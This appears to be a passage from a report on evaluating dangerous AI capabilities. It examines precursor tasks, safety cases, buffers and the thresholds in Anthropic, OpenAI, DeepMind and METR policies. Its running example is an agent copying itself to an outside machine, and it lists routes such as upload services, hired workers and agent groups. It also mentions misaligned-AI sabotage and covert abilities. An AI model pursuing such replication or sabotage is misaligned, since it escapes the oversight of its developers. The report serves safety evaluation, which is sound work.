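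Testing 300 models in laboratory trials is impractical, because two trials a year with four models each would take about 37 years, even if every model tested were dangerous. Evaluators can learn faster by looking for counterexamples, since a single well-measured one refutes a claim of strict necessity. They should pick models that seem likely to be dangerous without the component, such as ones with unusual training data, narrow specialist training or much better tools. O'Brien and colleagues needed only a few small models to show that stored biological knowledge was unnecessary when the prompt supplied the facts. If a determined search finds no counterexample, that is better evidence of necessity than finding none among the same number of ordinary models, though nobody can calculate a miss rate from it.

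## How designers justify the link they assume

There are too few dangerous models for test data alone to establish a link, so a developer who relies on an early-warning task also has to argue for the link. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require each developer to publish the assumptions behind its tests and a justification for each, leaving out anything that would help attackers. Outside experts would review them.

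### The assumptions to declare

Their list has ten entries, three for testing existing models and seven for forecasting future ones. The table shows how the five entries most relevant to the link apply to the copying example.

| Assumption | What it means for an agent that might copy itself | Barnett and Thiergart's view in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks are valid | An agent that fails a mock installation can't do a real one | Perhaps justifiable for human misuse, but not clearly for an AI acting alone |
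| The precursor is necessary | An agent that can't install a copy can't replicate | Nobody can justify this rigorously yet |
| The gap is large enough | A test falls between the first successful installation and the first replication | Nobody can justify this robustly, because no method predicts the gap |
| The developer tracks all inputs | It knows of every change in data, design and training that could improve the agent | Feasible if developers report honestly |
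| Forecasts are accurate | It can predict how much better the next version will be | This needs a track record, and none exists |

The developer's argument works only if all five assumptions hold. Suppose a reviewer thinks each is 90% likely to hold. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. To be 95% sure of all five, the reviewer would have to be about 99% sure of each, assuming independence. If any assumption is false, the developer loses the reason for calling the model safe, although the model isn't necessarily dangerous.

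Their conclusion about necessity doesn't hold for every component. Their doubt is about the order in which abilities appear during training, which nobody can predict well. A developer can avoid this problem by choosing an ability that the agent has to use whenever it replicates, such as getting the copy to run. That ability can't appear after replication does, but choosing it makes the gap harder to defend.

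Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators stop development unless the assumptions hold with very high probability. They also think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule would already stop any developer whose safety case depends on these tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had a milder rule, under which the company would treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was far enough below it. Both rules put the burden of proof on the developer, but the milder one protects people only if the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model that is actually above the threshold.

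### Where an inability argument states them

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The 2024 *Safety case template for frontier AI* breaks the claim that a model can't cause unacceptable harm by hacking into narrower claims. The developer identifies ways the harm could occur, derives test tasks from them, specifies how to run the tests, and connects the results to the original claim.

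This layout shows a reviewer where to object. A reviewer who knows another way to carry out an attack can challenge the list of routes. One who thinks a model could fail the puzzles and still hack a company can challenge the choice of tasks, and one who has a better harness can challenge the test conditions. The template accepts tasks that either resemble necessary steps or strongly predict success, so the developer should also state which it is claiming for each task. The developer would need a route analysis to support the first claim and data from past models to support the second.

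An inability argument no longer holds once the model gains the capability in question. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy even without safeguards, and that it expected this to end soon. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic anticipates the same change in arguments about sabotage by misaligned AI. A developer can at first rely heavily on what its models cannot do, but as the risk becomes harder to rule out, it will also need evidence about monitoring and the models' inclinations.

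The company's argument about sabotage already has this mixed form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, divides it into eight claims. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Most of the others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the damage, and one is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic lists among the limitations that models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly with scale. Because the argument also rests on other claims, an error about ability weakens it but no longer defeats it entirely.

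### Anthropic's two-to-eight-hour checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, treated a model's ability to replicate autonomously as a reason to strengthen safeguards. In October 2024 the company decided that replication skills at the level it had first considered did not require stronger safeguards. It replaced that threshold with a checkpoint that would prompt more testing, and added a new threshold for AI research.

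A model would cross the new research threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. Anthropic (2024) would conclude that a model had not crossed this threshold if it could not carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, which the company treated as an earlier ability.

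This is a claim of necessity, and for the entry-level researcher it is close to true by definition. The job involves writing and fixing software for hours at a time, so a model that can't do that can't do the whole job.

The claim is much weaker for dramatic acceleration. A model might speed up research by another route, such as thinking of better training methods and leaving the programming to people, or doing thousands of ten-minute tasks. When Anthropic split the threshold in two in 2025, it still treated the checkpoint as enough to rule out both, and the passage that sets this rule gives no argument for applying it to either threshold.

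The 2025 policy set stricter requirements for evidence in general. Anthropic had to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threats, including the "capability bottlenecks", which are close to necessary components. It had to show by testing that the model lacked the skills, explain the results, and check that a faulty test hadn't caused them. Its researchers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker to bring the skills out, using versions of the model without safety training. Anthropic also had to forecast, though only informally, how far scores might rise before the next full round of tests.

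Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between a warning and the dangerous capability it signaled. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it did not design its evaluations in one domain to establish that buffer, because its techniques could not give confident predictions. It relied on observation and rough estimates instead, and it dropped the sixfold figure from the new policy.

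Even an accurate sixfold buffer would have been thin. The 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute. A model that just stayed below the alarm at one test could therefore be four times further along at the next, which leaves a factor of

6 ÷ 4 = 1.5

before it reaches the dangerous capability. The developer would have to put its safeguards in place within that remaining increase.

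The checkpoint argument would fail if a model could contribute greatly to research without being able to do the software tasks. Even if the argument is right, it stops being useful once models can do the tasks, because the test can no longer show that a model is below the full threshold. The policy therefore required tests of the full threshold from that point. By February 2026, Anthropic was judging Claude Opus 4.6 against the full entry-level-researcher threshold. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but added that ruling the threshold out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

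### From a checkpoint to the pace of progress

Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. Under the version in force since July 2026, a model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably include automated research. Anthropic defines dramatic acceleration as overall AI capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. In its example, computing power and training efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). At double the rate, one year brings two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

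Failing the checkpoint tasks was supposed to show that a model lacked something needed for automated research, whereas the pace of progress is the outcome that Anthropic worries about. A developer who measures an outcome directly has no link to justify, but gets little or no lead time, because models are already speeding up research by the time the measurement shows it. OpenAI's framework includes a similar measure, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, which OpenAI labels a "lagging indicator". Anthropic's definition also counts a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet observed, which could give some lead time, but only if the company can justify its forecast.

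A developer still has to show what caused the acceleration. In July, Anthropic revised the definition to exclude cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate stays constant or falls. For example, if progress without AI would have fallen to half its old rate, and AI brings it back to the old rate, AI has doubled the pace but the threshold is not met. This is a defensible definition of runaway acceleration, because the slowdown could continue to offset the gains. It is weaker as an early warning, because progress would jump if the causes of the slowdown went away. Anthropic concedes that the threshold has been difficult to make measurable, and suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds may be sensible.

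In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from models automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people are poor at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but because of other evidence, such as METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

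METR also objected that the argument overlooked a route to the harm, because AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it. Showing only that AI can't fully automate research doesn't rule out this acceleration. After Anthropic revised the report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeated this objection but no longer criticized how the company presented its evidence.

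A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that by August the company's best task-based evaluations of research ability had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the results to distinguish between them. According to SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, Anthropic still judged that progress had not doubled but was less confident than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

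METR also estimated the pace directly. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. A threshold of 2 is in the middle of that range, so the estimate isn't precise enough to show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in a share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that it already has.

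Readers can't easily settle the disagreement themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Review by an outside body that has seen the evidence is a reasonable substitute for publication, but readers then have to trust the reviewer's judgement of the link as well as the developer's.

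### OpenAI's proxies and Deep Dives

OpenAI's 2025 framework relies mainly on calibrated indicators. The company runs automated tests, called Scalable Evaluations, on every model the framework covers. The tests measure "proxies" for a dangerous capability, and the company sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. A model that reaches the threshold may have the capability. The company checks what the proxies suggest through slower and more expensive work called Deep Dives, which can include attacks by human experts, outside evaluations and laboratory studies.

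OpenAI wants its evaluations to have high precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and high recall (the share of dangerous models that set off an alarm). This is the right standard for an indicator, but OpenAI's description of the tests gives no minimum for either figure. The company asserts that the proxies approximate the threshold, and the Deep Dives are supposed to provide the evidence.

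How much evidence Deep Dives provide depends on which models receive them. The framework commits the company to periodic Deep Dives, but it also lets the internal Safety Advisory Group clear a model without further work if all its automated scores stay below their thresholds. If the company did Deep Dives mostly on models that set off an alarm, it would find false alarms but not the dangerous capabilities that the automated tests had missed.

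In the earlier example of 1,000 models, 80 of the 215 with a high indicator score were dangerous, so Deep Dives on all 215 would reveal a precision of 37%. The recall was 80%, but nobody could calculate it without finding the 20 dangerous models among the 785 low scorers. Deep Dives on 30 randomly chosen low scorers would have only about a 55% chance of including any of those 20. A developer who wants to rely on low scores has to run some of its most expensive tests on models that look safe.

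OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model might do later, even though it tests versions that rarely refuse and uses the best software available. It recognises that a result may no longer hold after it releases a model's weights, allows customers to fine-tune the model or adds major features, and any of these can require a new assessment. A smaller model derived from one that was below the threshold normally needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This exception is only as reliable as the evidence that the original model was below the threshold.

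OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, keeps the automated proxies. In it, OpenAI notes that some evaluations can help to rule out a capability even though passing them does not establish that a model has it. Such evaluations test for a necessary component. OpenAI does not identify which of its evaluations are of this kind, which a reader needs to know to judge what a low score means.

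In the same document, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. Stating these conditions is useful because otherwise the justification could stand indefinitely. The company also reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that it had done so.

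### Google DeepMind's safety buffer

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues mainly from timing, saying that the alarm should go off at least one safety buffer before the dangerous capability arrives. This explains why developers need a buffer, but not how large it has to be.

The company's milestone method is one way to estimate the distance when a model never completes the whole task. An estimated success rate of one in 100 suggests that a model is closer than a rate of one in 10,000 does. But as Højmark and colleagues' results show, the estimate would be invalid if the model could complete the task in a way the milestones don't describe, and the buffer would look larger than it was.

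A buffer measured only in effective compute or only in months can run out early, so a developer can set a limit in each unit and retest at whichever comes first. Anthropic's 2025 policy did this, with limits of a fourfold increase in effective compute and six months of improvements made after training.

### METR's template for developers behind the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* uses the same two limits. It is a draft policy for companies whose models are well behind the best, and it lets them begin with cheap tests. A company treats its model as safe from catastrophic risk, without a full assessment, if three conditions hold:

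- The model scores below set levels on general benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming.
- It scores well below human experts and leading models of early 2024 on benchmarks closer to the dangers, such as laboratory protocols and finding software flaws.
- Nobody has trained it specially on chemical or biological data.

The general scores are correlated indicators. The implicit argument is that a model weaker than those of early 2024 on everything measured is unlikely to be more dangerous than they were. METR gives no measured correlation between the scores and danger, and calls simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy. To compensate, it recommends setting conservative levels, but it leaves each company to choose the numbers.

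A company must stay below every level, so one high score is enough to trigger the full assessment. How much this helps depends on how independent the benchmarks are. Suppose that each of three benchmarks flags 80% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, at least one of the three flags

1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%

of the dangerous models and 39% of the harmless ones. If one general factor determines all three results, the figures stay at 80% and 15%, and the second and third benchmarks add nothing.

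The condition about special training covers models with more knowledge of hazardous biology or chemistry than their general scores suggest. The template has no equivalent condition for hacking or AI research, where it relies on the benchmarks alone. Tools newer than early 2024 could also invalidate the argument without changing any benchmark score.

For more capable models, METR instead uses tasks that seem to be prerequisites for the dangerous capability, meaning that an AI that failed them would very likely lack it. As "seem" and "very likely" indicate, this link rests on the evaluators' judgement. The evaluators then show that the model fails the tasks even after a serious attempt to make it succeed, of the kind an attacker with the weights might make, including fine-tuning, better tools and groups of agents. An outside organisation has to review the resulting report and decide which capabilities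 it rules out.

For each danger, the template also asks companies to publish the score below which they are confident that a model lacks the capability, and their best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. For the copying example, a company might publish 20% and 60% on a test of installing software. A model that scores 40% would then be neither cleared nor presumed dangerous, and critics could check both numbers against later models. Most published policies would be easier to assess if they included both scores.

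### A justification for the copying example

Suppose a developer wants to keep using an agent without special safeguards against replication. The developer could justify relying on a test as follows. All the numbers are invented.

The argument begins with a claim specific enough to be shown false: over the next month, a group of up to ten of these agents, using any publicly available software but no human help, has at most a 5% chance of getting a copy running on an outside machine within 20 attempts. The developer must separately justify 5% as an acceptable risk, and may not be able to for a harm this severe.

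The route analysis starts from the earlier tree of routes to replication. Some routes don't involve renting a server, but every route requires turning the agent's weights into a running copy on the new machine. The developer therefore tests whether the agents can get a copy running by any means, on practice machines with many different configurations. It supplies the weights and the machines so that failure at an earlier step can't hide this ability.

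The agents fail in all 1,200 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the developer could be 95% confident that the success rate per attempt is below 0.25%, which gives at most a 4.9% chance of success in 20 attempts. But real agents could learn from their failures or save their progress. The developer can allow for this by organising the same 1,200 attempts as 60 campaigns of 20, in which the agents keep their notes and partial results. No success in 60 campaigns gives the bound

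1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

for a whole campaign. This is the same figure, but now only the campaigns have to be independent of one another.

Data from past models provide less support. Five earlier models, each from a different developer, could replicate in a practice network, and all five could also get a copy to run when given the weights and a machine. The test for this component would therefore have missed none of them, but five models can't rule out a miss rate as high as 45%. The developer also tried to create a counterexample by giving weaker models unusual tools and specialist training, but did not succeed. The developer should state that the claim depends mainly on the route analysis, with the past models as a check.

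Doubts about that analysis soon outweigh doubts about the test. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that the developer has overlooked a route, and assumes the worst, that the agents would certainly succeed by it. Taking 4.9% as the chance of success if the analysis is right, the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.049 = 9.6%

Running ten times as many campaigns without a success would reduce this only to about 5.5%, and no amount of testing would bring it below 5%. The developer would do better to pay outsiders to look for missing routes, and it can start with the alternatives it already knows.

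| Alternative route | How the justification deals with it |
|---|---|
| A ready-made installation program | The agents have such programs during the test |
| A commercial service that runs models its customers upload | The test includes a mock service and counts its use as success |
| Several agents that share the work | Groups of ten take the test, and the claim does not cover larger groups |
| A hired worker who installs the copy | Outside the claim, so it needs a separate test |
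| Sending requests to the developer's own servers from outside | No copy of the weights leaves, so this needs separate monitoring |
| Running a different model on the outside machine | Outside the definition of replication, but possibly just as harmful |

The claim covers only this version of the agent. To continue training, the developer also needs a safety margin. At each of the five developers, the first earlier model that could get a copy to run appeared four to nine months before the first that could replicate. The developer plans for the shortest gap, four months. It tests every month and needs two months to build safeguards, so it needs a gap of at least three months, which leaves one month to spare.

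That month disappears if progress becomes a third faster than it was when the gaps were measured, because four months' progress then takes three. If the pace of progress doubles, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the gap shrinks to two months. After waiting a month for the next test, the developer could have one month left to do two months' work.

Finally, the developer lists the changes that would invalidate the justification. It does this before any of them happen, when it has no reason to explain them away.

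| Change | What it undermines | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Four times the effective compute, or new training in managing servers | The test result | Repeats the campaigns with the new version |
| A new kind of tool, or a harness that adds ten points on a harmless installation benchmark | The test result | Repeats the campaigns with the tool or harness |
| Any model that replicates after failing the test | The necessity of the component, or the quality of the test | Withdraws the claim until it knows which |
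| A newly discovered route | The route analysis | Redoes the analysis and tests the new route |
| Progress more than a third faster than when the gaps were measured | The safety margin | Tests more often and starts building safeguards before an alarm |
| A month without any of these changes | The assumption that nothing relevant has gone unnoticed | Reviews the claim and renews or withdraws it |
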